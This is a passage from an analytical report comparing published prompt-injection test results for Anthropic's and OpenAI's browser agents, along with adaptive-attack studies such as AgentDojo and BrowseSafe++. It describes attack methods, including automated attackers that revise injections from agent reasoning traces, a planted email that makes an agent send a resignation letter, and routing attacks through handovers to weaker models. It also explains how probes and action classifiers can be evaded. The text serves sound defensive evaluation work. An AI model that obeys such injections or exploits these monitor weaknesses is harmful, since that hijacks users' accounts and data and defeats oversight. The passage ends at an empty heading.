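Anthropic published new injection tests when it opened Claude for Chrome to all Max subscribers in November 2025, and again when it made the extension, by then called Claude in Chrome, generally available on every paid plan in August 2026. In the headline results, the attack success rate with safeguards on fell from 11.2% at the pilot to 1.4% for the best model in November, and to between 0 and 0.3% for the newest models in August.

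However, each of these figures comes from a different test. In August, Anthropic also ran its newest attacks against the model and safeguards of November 2025, and 16.7% of them succeeded. The agent's 1.4% score when Anthropic widened access therefore considerably understated how easy it was to hijack, at least for attackers as skilled as those who wrote the newer attacks.

### An automated attacker with 100 attempts

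For the November test, Anthropic used an automated "Best-of-N" attacker, a program that generates many versions of an attack and relies on one working. It tried and combined injection techniques that Anthropic already knew to be effective. It had 100 attempts in each environment (a staged setting with a task for the agent). Anthropic calls the attacker adaptive but doesn't explain how much it used failed attempts to improve later ones.

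| Model | Model only | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improvement came from changes to both training and safeguards. Anthropic had trained its models on simulated web pages containing injections, and rewarded them for recognising the planted instructions and refusing to follow them. This may be why Opus 4.5, the newest model in the test, did better than the others without added safeguards. Anthropic had also improved the classifiers that scan incoming content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and changed how it steered Claude after a classifier flagged something.

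The classifiers made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards had a rate of 2.0%, compared with 8.0% for Opus 4.5 on its own.

All of these rates are per attempt and exclude attempts in which the agent never saw the attack. Each figure in the table is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. At 100 attempts per environment, that implies about 32 environments, or more if the agents often did not see the attack. At a rate of 1.4%, attacks must have succeeded against the protected Opus 4.5 about 30 to 45 times. Those successes could all have come from one environment or been spread across nearly all of them. If they were spread out, an attacker with 100 attempts would almost always succeed at least once.

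Anthropic didn't publish the scenario-level rate that would settle this. That rate can be much higher than the rate for a single attempt, as a later computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 showed. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic was fairly careful in its claims, writing that even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. It noted that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, so it already had reason to expect worse results from a test with human attackers.

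### Why the original safeguards did so little

In the pilot, the new safeguards cut the attack success rate by about half. In November, the same launch configuration cut it by 22% for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, 8% for Haiku 4.5 and 5% for Opus 4.5.

Even these small effects are uncertain, because attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together. If each rate rests on 2,700 attempts spread over 32 environments, and the correlation within environments is just 0.1, the effective-sample formula from the pilot gives about 290 independent attempts per rate. A difference as large as Sonnet 4's drop from 13.8% to 10.7% would then arise by chance about one time in four. The drop to 2.0% under the improved safeguards would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

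The choice of baseline doesn't explain the weaker result either. The pilot's baseline apparently included some older protections, while the November baseline was the model with no safeguards. The November comparison therefore measured the combined effect of at least as many safeguards, and should have shown a larger effect.

A likelier explanation is that the attacks had changed. Anthropic built the first classifiers while it was studying the pilot's attacks, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize those attacks better than injections in general. A program that keeps recombining techniques will produce many versions they haven't seen. Or the newer models may have learned to resist the same blatant attacks that the classifiers caught, leaving the classifiers less to add. That fits Opus 4.5 but not Haiku 4.5, which was nearly as vulnerable as the Sonnet models and still gained little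 from the classifiers.

Either way, the halving measured at the pilot applied only to those safeguards against those attacks, and it poorly predicted how the same safeguards would perform three months later.

### A saturated test and its replacement

By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that none of the attacks in the old browser test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without safeguards outside the model. Anthropic retired the test because it could no longer show which of these models was safer or whether the next one had improved.

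The zeros are real progress, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic adds every attack that succeeds against a current model to a library it uses to train future models and safeguards. This is a sensible way to build defences, but it means that an old test increasingly covers techniques used in training. A zero could reflect either general resistance to injections or training on those particular techniques.

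For the replacement test, Anthropic used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Of the attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Opus 4.5 without further safeguards and 3.8% against Opus 5. With the strongest safeguards that were available in November 2025, the rate for Opus 4.5 fell only slightly, to 16.7%.

In November the improved safeguards had cut this model's rate by 83%, but safeguards from that period cut it by 5% on the new attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the two August rates are based on. If there were about 1,300, as in a similar test that July, the difference of 0.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The older safeguards may have had no effect on these attacks.

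The original safeguards had followed the same pattern, halving the rate in the test Anthropic published with them but doing little in the next one. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a safeguard's first published result is likely to be its best.

### How much of the rise comes from stronger attacks

Anthropic changed several things besides the attackers between the tests, so the rise from 1.4% to 16.7% should not be attributed entirely to better attackers.

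| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Automated combinations of known techniques | Attacks from professional red-teamers |
| Product | Claude for Chrome | Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent that can use the browser |
| Extended thinking | Off | On |
| Grading | A grader model that is no longer available | A more capable grading system, with manual review of successes |
| Attempts per environment | 100 | Probably 10, as in the July test |

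Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length in writing before it acts, may account for much of the rise in the unprotected rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published that July, includes browser results for the older Opus 4.8, against which attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time without thinking and 31.5% with it. If thinking raised Opus 4.5's unprotected rate by the same proportion, the rate would have gone from 8.0% to about 14% with no change in the attacks, which would explain most of the rise to 17.6%.

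That assumption is very uncertain, because thinking doesn't affect every model in the same way. In the July test, Opus 5 did slightly better with thinking (3.70%) than without it (4.30%). This comparison is itself slightly doubtful, because Anthropic later disclosed that thinking had been turned on in some "without thinking" runs of its newest models in coding and computer-use tests. Anthropic didn't list the browser test among those affected, and the error wouldn't apply to Opus 4.8, an older model.

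The new grading lowers the measured success rates because it counts fewer failed attacks as successes, so the November rates were probably somewhat too high and the true rise was probably larger than it looks. The number of attempts doesn't explain the rise either. Both figures are averages over attempts, and an attacker with 100 attempts has more chances to improve its methods than one with ten.

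The effect of changing the product is harder to judge. Claude Cowork gives the model different instructions and tools, and Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of the two products on the same attacks.

"Stronger attacks" can also mean either that individual attacks improved or that weak ones were left out. The November average included every weak variant the program tried. For the browser test it published in September 2026, Anthropic generated the attacks by testing them against one model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the others. If the August test used the same method and kept mainly the attacks that worked, leaving out the weak ones would by itself have raised the rate. OpenAI's 31 scenarios for Operator had a similar bias. The distinction matters less to a user than to a statistician, because a competent attacker also discards attacks that fail.

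Comparing results within each test avoids most of these problems. In November, Anthropic presumably used the same product, thinking setting and grader to test Opus 4.5 with and without the improved safeguards, and presumably kept these conditions constant within the August test too. Yet the safeguards removed 83% of successes in one test and 5% in the other. Thinking might have raised the attack success rate with safeguards from 1.4% to 2.5%, if it had the same effect as on Opus 4.8, but probably not to 16.7%.

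The new attacks are probably the main reason the safeguards stopped working, though they may be only a minor reason for the rise in the unprotected rate. But Anthropic describes the August set-up only as Opus 4.5 "running with probes". If the Chrome extension had other protections in November that Cowork lacked, those would account for part of the difference.

### Probes and the action classifier

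In response, Anthropic improved its scanning of incoming content and added a check on the agent's actions. It calls the combination auto mode.

Anthropic calls its content detectors probes and first deployed them with Opus 4.5. When Claude opens a page or an email, a probe scans the content for likely injections before Claude acts on it. If the probe flags something, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. The warning doesn't remove the suspicious text, so Claude still has to make the right decision.

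The action classifier compares what Claude is about to do, such as opening a new site or typing into a page, with the user's original request. If the two don't match, the classifier blocks the action.

When Claude opens the planted email that tells an agent to forward confidential messages, the probe may spot the instruction. If the probe misses it and Claude is deceived, Claude will try to send messages to an outside address. The classifier can then block the attempt without recognising the injection, because the user asked only for draft replies.

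Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If their failures really were independent, the combined rate would be easy to calculate:

rate with both layers = rate with neither × share the probes miss × share the classifier misses

If 30% of attacks succeed without defenses and two layers of defense each miss one attack in 20, 0.075% of attacks would succeed, or fewer than one in 1,000.

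The layers check different things, but this doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. The closer an attack stays to the user's task, the harder it should be for either layer to detect. For example, a planted message that asks to move a meeting to Thursday looks like ordinary office mail, so a probe may let it through. If the user has asked Claude to sort out the week's calendar, moving the meeting also fits the request, so the classifier may allow it.

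Attacks that aim only to change Claude's answer could be another weak spot. If hidden text on a shopping page leads Claude to recommend the wrong product, Claude may never take an unusual action for the classifier to block, so the model and the probes would have to catch the attack. Attacks of this kind were also the more successful ones in *BrowseSafe++*, though that test didn't include auto mode.

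### Raw and protected rates on 129 scenarios

The July browser test shows how effective these layers can be. Anthropic ran 129 scenarios that it had kept out of training, with ten attempts in each, and a program checked whether each attack worked. The table gives the results with extended thinking.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Attempts that succeeded with auto mode | Scenarios with a success |
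|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder's headline on these results, which suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser, gives the model too much credit. Opus 5 still failed in 11 scenarios on its own and in none with auto mode on. The same protection cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from about 406, nearly a third of attempts, to one. Auto mode was responsible for most of the older model's safety, and would have been for Mythos 5 too.

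No customer uses Claude Cowork without probes, but the raw rates still matter because they show how often attacks would succeed if an attacker got past the outer layers. Those layers stopped about 380 attacks that would otherwise have worked against Mythos 5, and about 48 against Opus 5. The two models have the same protected rate, but Mythos 5 depends far more on its safeguards. It was also among Anthropic's most capable models, so greater capability evidently doesn't bring resistance to injections.

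Anthropic's browser tables don't include a rate for probes alone, so it's hard to tell which layer was responsible for the improvement. The probes of November 2025 had almost no effect on the red-teamers' attacks. Anthropic has since trained them on more kinds of attack, but in a July test of computer use, probes alone lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%. The action classifier therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement in the browser. This matters to users who turn off automatic approval and go back to reviewing actions themselves. They rely on the probes and their own attention, and neither the raw rates nor the zeros measure that combination.

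As with the pilot, Anthropic didn't publish how often the safeguards block harmless actions with these results. A low attack success rate is worth less if false alarms lead people to turn the protection off.

### How adaptive the test was

In July Anthropic described the browser test as adaptive and warned that its tests were harsher than real life. It argued that real attackers usually don't know exactly which system they face, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed.

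The point about detection is reasonable. The other point is weaker for a product on general sale, since an attacker can buy a subscription and practise against the same agent in private. The attacker still wouldn't know what a particular victim will ask the agent to do, which could make many attacks fail.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, no longer calls the browser test adaptive. It describes attacks that came from testing against Opus 4.7 and that Anthropic then used on newer models. If the July attacks were produced the same way, nobody revised them after seeing how Opus 5 responded.

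These were still serious attacks, as the raw rates for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 show. But Anthropic doesn't report whether auto mode was running while the red-teamers developed them. If it wasn't, the red-teamers had no reason to write attacks that would get past an action classifier, and no way to find out which ones did. The zeros would then show that auto mode stops strong attacks on the model, but not how well it would stop attacks aimed at auto mode itself. The November 2025 safeguards also looked strong until Anthropic tested them against different attacks.

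### The September 2026 results

In September's 110 scenarios, auto mode again stopped every attack on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It also stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, but one of 1,100 attempts (0.09%) succeeded against Fable 5. In August, Fable 5's attack success rate with auto mode was 0.3%, and Anthropic rated all of those successes low-severity.

Of the 29 successful attacks behind Fable 5.1's raw rate of 2.64%, 21 occurred in attempts that involved a handover to an older model. Anthropic restricts what its Fable models may do in cybersecurity and biology, and when a classifier detects a request in one of these fields, it can have an older model answer instead. September's browser test was the first to include these handovers. In 20 of the 21 cases, the attack succeeded against Opus 4.8.

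| Model that handled the request | Share of attempts | Successes | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 itself | 84% | 8 | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.8, after a handover | 11% | 20 | 17% |
| Opus 5, after a handover | 5% | 1 | 2% |

Anthropic hands cybersecurity requests to an older model because it can do less damage with them, but that model is also much easier to hijack, so the safeguard increased the risk of prompt injection. The attempts that triggered a handover may have contained more dangerous attacks than the rest, so the rates aren't a fair comparison of the models. Still, the one success against Fable 5 with auto mode on also followed a handover to Opus 4.8. An attacker targeting Fable 5.1 would have an obvious reason to try to trigger a handover first, but Anthropic's test doesn't show how well that would work.

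The September results also show that the raw rates are unstable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model with different restrictions, yet Mythos 5 had a raw rate of 29.7% in July and Fable 5 had 6.04% in September. Handovers are unlikely to explain the lower figure, because Opus 4.8 did even worse than Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic had also changed the set of scenarios and ran the September test with the model set to high effort, but it doesn't say what caused the gap. The rate for Opus 5 also fell, from 3.70% to 2.09%, though Anthropic announced no change to the model. A difference of a few percentage points between two of Anthropic's system cards may therefore reflect changes in the test more than differences between the models.

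Newer models may also recognise when they are being tested, which complicates the results. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models it released that November are again one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic audited this model in staged situations, looking for internal signs that the model thought it was being tested and let this influence a decision. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

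That audit covered general behaviour, not injections, but a model might also recognise that a staged inbox with a planted email is a test. If that makes the model more suspicious, the measured attack success rate will be lower than the rate in a real inbox. Anthropic could check this by making some scenarios more realistic than others and seeing whether attacks succeed more often in those.

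## ChatGPT agent and Atlas: wider release and an automated attacker

OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, six months after the pilot began. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), Pro users and subscribers to the cheaper Plus and Team plans got access, though not yet in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Pro users could send it 400 messages a month and the others 40. OpenAI says Enterprise and Edu customers got access on 8 August.

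The new agent could also reach more than Operator could. Besides a visual browser, it had a text browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors that let it read from services such as Gmail and GitHub. Users could log it in to other websites and schedule it to repeat a task every week. An attacker could now use a malicious web page to try to get at the user's mail within a single task. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and the larger number of users made the agent riskier overall than Operator. To limit the harm, it turned off ChatGPT's memory in the agent and restricted what the terminal could download.

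On 21 October, OpenAI followed with Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. It was available to Mac users worldwide, including those on the free plan, but the agent was limited to a preview for Plus, Pro and Business users (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). ChatGPT agent had previously worked on a separate virtual computer, but in Atlas it worked in the user's own browser, with access to browsing history and logged-in sites. It couldn't run code in the browser, download files or open other programs, and users could choose a logged-out mode. OpenAI published no new injection rates with Atlas. It referred readers to the safety document from July and warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

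Neither product still exists in its original form. Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the closure as a reshuffle rather than a retreat from browsing. OpenAI moved the browser agent into its desktop app, its coding product Codex and a Chrome extension, according to its post *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, ChatGPT users reported that agent mode had also disappeared and been replaced by a product called ChatGPT Work.

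Atlas's successors can do more than it could at launch. By October 2026 the Chrome extension could read open tabs, fill in forms, send messages and download files, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026). In November OpenAI introduced computer-use agents for healthcare software (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

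### Four injection tests for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had published a single attack success rate for Operator, measured on 31 scenarios. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the share of cases in which the agent resisted attack on each of four tests. The table converts these shares to attack success rates and compares the agent with the January and May versions of Operator.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (January) | Operator (May) |
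|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempted data theft, text browser | 0.5% | not given | not given |
| The same, visual browser | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 33% | 42% | 25% |

The lowest rate, 0.5%, came from synthetic examples. The rate was ten times as high for the visual browser, which OpenAI tested with scenarios its red-teamers had found. The tests differ in other ways, so the source of the attacks may not explain the whole gap, but the 0.5% is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve.

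ChatGPT agent also did slightly worse than the May version of Operator in both data-theft tests, although OpenAI was giving it access to more private data. The differences may be due to chance. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases, but if each test had 100, a gap as large as the one between 33% and 25% would arise by chance about one time in five. Still, the results give no evidence that the new agent protected data better than the one it replaced.

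All these rates are for the model alone. Monitors, confirmations and watch mode would have stopped some of the attacks, but OpenAI didn't publish a rate with all the safeguards switched on.

### An attacker that rehearses

In December 2025 OpenAI updated the agent in Atlas after an AI model built to attack the agent found a new class of injections that worked. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this automated attacker works. OpenAI trained it by trial and error (reinforcement learning), rewarding successful attacks so that the model became more likely to repeat what had worked.

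The attacker proposes an injection, such as the text of an email, and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the text during a task, then returns a full record of the agent's actions and written reasoning. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and runs the simulation again. It repeats this several times before choosing a final version.

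The record is much more useful than a pass or fail because it can show whether the agent overlooked the injection, noticed and distrusted it, or started to obey and then got stuck. Each case calls for a different revision. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so an outside attacker would have to guess why an attack failed.

The attacker uses the simulations to improve the attack it is working on, and training on many attacks makes it better at writing new ones. OpenAI reports that the attacker could get an agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

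In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker places an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent finds the email, takes the instructions as genuine and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

Like Operator, the agent was supposed to ask for confirmation before sending an email. In the July tests, which involved no attacks, ChatGPT agent had asked before sending 99.9% of high-stakes messages, a category that surely includes resignations. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the injection got past the confirmation step or the demonstration ran without one.

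### Retraining the agent

When the attacker finds a successful attack, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. The agent learns to ignore the planted instructions and continue with the user's task. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitors and the model's safety instructions. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can have the attacker imitate and develop it. OpenAI had sent a retrained agent to all Atlas users by the time it described the process.

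OpenAI did not publish a success rate from before or after the update. Techlicious noted that the company also hadn't said whether its updates had reduced successful attacks in real use. The demonstration shows that OpenAI found at least one serious attack before announcing a fix, but not how many similar attacks still worked afterwards.

*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who thinks this kind of testing catches "obvious failures" without changing the underlying problem. He wants much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. "Obvious" seems too dismissive a word for failures found by an attacker that can plan over dozens of steps. OpenAI partly agrees with him about the underlying problem, since it expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.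 Its advice to users, such as staying logged out where possible and giving the agent narrow tasks, would reduce the harm from attacks that get through.

That advice conflicts with some of the product's development. In February 2026, OpenAI made the Atlas agent more persistent on tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. This made the agent more useful, but each extra email it reads could contain an injection.

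### GPT-Red and the 2026 results

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, which the company had by July 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training the GPT-5.6 family of models, the largest of which is called Sol.

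OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios that weren't in GPT-Red's training. Against the older model GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. This conflicts with Anthropic's earlier view that people are better than automated systems at red-teaming. However, OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side had per scenario, which heavily affects these success rates.

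On 3 August OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). They cover direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, and the indirect kind that threatens browser agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attempts and 3.77% of indirect attempts succeeded against Sol. The indirect rates for the smaller models, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%.

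The relevant figure for browser agents is 3.77%, which applies to content written by strangers. It is about 75 times the 0.05% figure, which matters little here because users of these agents are the victims of an attack rather than its source.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, reports large improvements. The table again gives attack success rates, where OpenAI mostly published resistance.

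| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks by GPT-Red | Attempts | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Attempts | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Indirect attacks collected by Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Message board with improper instructions | Runs in which the agent followed them | 52% | 0% |

The 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, came from competitions held in early 2026 and covered coding, computer use and other tools. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's on these attacks, compared with about an eighteenth of Sol's on GPT-Red's indirect attacks.

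The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference. If 15 attempts each had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% that Gray Swan measured. A likelier reason is that OpenAI used the same approach to train and test Astra. In a separate test of jailbreaks, where users try to obtain forbidden help, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It doesn't describe a similar precaution for its own injection tests, so Gray Swan's attacks are probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker. But those attacks came from competitions that ended months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it.

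### Which results apply to browsing

None of these figures is a success rate for attacks on OpenAI's browser agent with all its safeguards on. Gray Swan's figure combines computer use with coding and other tools. GPT-Red's indirect scenarios include files and the output of other software as well as planted web content. In the July announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that Sol resisted more than 97% of attacks on browsing benchmarks, but groups these with benchmarks for developer tools. OpenAI calls these benchmarks saturated, although at a rate just above 97%, nearly 3% of attacks would still succeed.

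The message-board test comes closest to a browser attack. OpenAI gave the model a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI presents this as a test of unwanted communication between agents, but the posts fit the definition of an indirect injection. The company had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate doesn't estimate everyday risk. The gap between that rate and Sol's 3.77% does show how much Sol's results depended on the kind of attack.

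OpenAI also tested Astra on browser and computer tasks in realistic workplace software. Under the default confirmation rules, 3.0% of Astra's runs ended in a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, compared with 8.0% of Sol's. The tasks used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so these rates measure the agents' mistakes, not their resistance to attackers.

### Whether wide release helps the defender

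OpenAI believes it can stay ahead of attackers because it has access to its models' internals, knows its own defences and has far more computing power. It trained GPT-Red on a scale comparable to some of its largest post-training runs, which few attackers could afford. A company with many users can also see more attacks, and a fix for one user's problem can protect all the others. With Astra, the company began using tools to monitor all outside use of the model for signs of misaligned behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This monitoring is not specific to injections but might catch some hijacked agents.

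A simple model shows how wide release could help. Suppose that a new attack hijacks a certain number of agents a day, that the company notices each hijacking with a small probability, and that it needs some time to send out a fix. Then:

expected hijackings before the fix = 1/q + λT

Here q is the probability of noticing any one hijacking, λ is the number of hijackings a day, and T is the number of days between noticing the attack and fixing it. The table assumes that the attack hijacks one user in 1,000 each day, that the company notices one hijacking in 1,000, and that a fix takes one day, about as long as OpenAI took to update Operator's monitor.

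| Users | Average time until noticed | Hijackings before the fix | Hijackings per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 days | 1,010 | 101 |
| 10 million | 2.4 hours | 11,000 | 1.1 |

Each user is much safer in the larger group because the company notices the attack much sooner, but the total number of hijackings is about eleven times as high. A quick fix also matters more in the larger group. If the fix took two weeks, about as long as Rehberger's attack on Operator kept working after he reported it, the larger group would suffer about 141,000 hijackings and the smaller one 1,140. The model assumes that attackers make the same effort per user however many users there are, which is doubtful.

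An internal attacker can improve on this by finding attacks before they harm anyone. How much this helps depends on whether it finds the same attacks as outsiders. OpenAI says its attacker found strategies that were missing from outside reports, but it would be more useful to know how many of the externally reported attacks the attacker had already found.

Access to a model's internals may also help an attacker less than it seems. OpenAI set GPT-Red against Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated copy whose actions it could observe, but incomplete knowledge of the real agent's model and software. After practising on the copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. An outsider with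 a capable model and a good enough copy might do the same, and a subscriber to a browser agent doesn't need a copy because they can practise on the agent itself.

Retraining doesn't always eliminate even a known type of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found a kind of direct injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. After OpenAI had trained several generations of models with its automated attackers, its success rate against Sol was "below 10%". This is a big improvement, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may still succeed.

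OpenAI could test whether scale helps by giving outside red-teamers equal time to attack an old and a new version of the agent, with fresh attacks for each. It could also publish how long real attacks last before it fixes them, and the number of hijackings it finds per million tasks as the number of users grows. If scale does help, both figures should fall over time, even as attackers adapt. The hijacking count would miss attacks that the monitors can't recognise, so OpenAI would also need to review a random sample of tasks closely.

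OpenAI already makes comparable estimates for other problems. Before releasing Sol, it replayed a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the last reply, and forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment rules. When it checked the method on an older model, the forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates. Injections would be harder to study this way, because an agent's actions change the pages it sees next. But even a rough estimate of how often agents encounter injections and follow them would support OpenAI's argument better than another measurement of how often its own automated attacker succeeds.

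## Tests that gave attackers more tries, feedback and people

Each success rate that OpenAI and Anthropic published applies to one level of attacker effort. Other testers varied that effort by allowing more tries, showing the attacker why an attack had failed, or offering prizes to hundreds of people. In the most extreme case, the original attacks worked on 0.6% of tasks, and repeated revision raised that to 95%. Some models were much more resistant, but tests with fixed attacks did little to predict which ones.

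### Attacks written for one model

CAISI published an early experiment of this kind in January 2025, six days before OpenAI released Operator. It attacked an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests ran in AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a team chat.

The model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model, the strongest of which worked 81% of the time.

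The red-teamers developed their attacks on some of the office tasks, and CAISI tested them on others it had held back. The attacks also worked in the bank, the travel service and the team chat. The 81% success rate therefore didn't depend on tailoring an attack to each test case, and CAISI suggested that real attackers may not need detailed knowledge of the environment.

Repeating an attack also helped. When CAISI allowed 25 tries, the success rate rose from 57% to 80%. This increase was smaller, partly because those attacks already worked more than half the time.

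Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these rates don't describe current agents. But the rate rose from 11% to 81% without any change to the model, so anyone who had seen only the first figure would have badly misjudged the model's safety.

### Up to 64 versions of the same attack

*BrowseSafe++*, from Perplexity and two American universities, repeated the exercise in October 2026 with newer models and an automated attacker. It started with a set of injections, most of which Perplexity's browser agent had encountered on real websites. The researchers copied each injection unchanged into a rewritten page, then ran an agent on that page in a sandbox, a closed test environment containing invented files, messages and private data.

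A program checks whether the agent has done what the attacker wanted. If it hasn't, an AI model reads the record of the run to work out why, and another rewrites the injection. The sandbox returns to its starting state and the agent runs again. The attacker can change the injection's wording, format or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions, sorted by strategy, so it doesn't use every attempt on one bad strategy.

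The researchers allowed up to 64 attempts, including the original, on each of 1,024 tasks. The first column of figures gives the share of tasks on which the original attack worked, and the other three give the share on which at least one of the 64 attempts worked.

| Target | Original attack | Answer-only goals | Goals that change something | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
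| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

The original attacks were a poor guide to which models were most vulnerable once the attacker could revise them. They worked on Sonnet 5 four times as often as on GPT-5.5, but after revision they worked on Sonnet 5 less than half as often as on GPT-5.5. Kimi K2 looked almost as safe as GPT-5.5 at first but was the most vulnerable of the seven models after revision.

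The low rates in the first column also reflect the quality of the attacks more than the resistance of the agents. In a separate test on pages from the same collection, an AI judge assessed whether each agent had followed the injection at all. Sonnet 5 did so on at least a fifth of the pages, although it had correctly labelled the same pages as attacks when asked to classify them. The two tests used different instructions and criteria, so the gap between a fifth and 2.05% is only approximate. But it fits the earlier finding by Evtimov and colleagues that agents often start to obey an injection without completing the attacker's goal. Many injections found on real websites may be poor at getting an agent to complete the attacker's task.

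The attacker's goal matters a great deal for the more resistant models. Against Sonnet 5, attacks meant only to alter the agent's answer worked five times as often as those meant to change something in an application. Against Kimi K2, the difference was slight. For a Sonnet 5 user who mainly fears deleted mail, the relevant figure is the 7.90%, or about 23 of 291 tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 12%. The test left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the rate for those products should be lower.

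### Detectors against a persistent attacker

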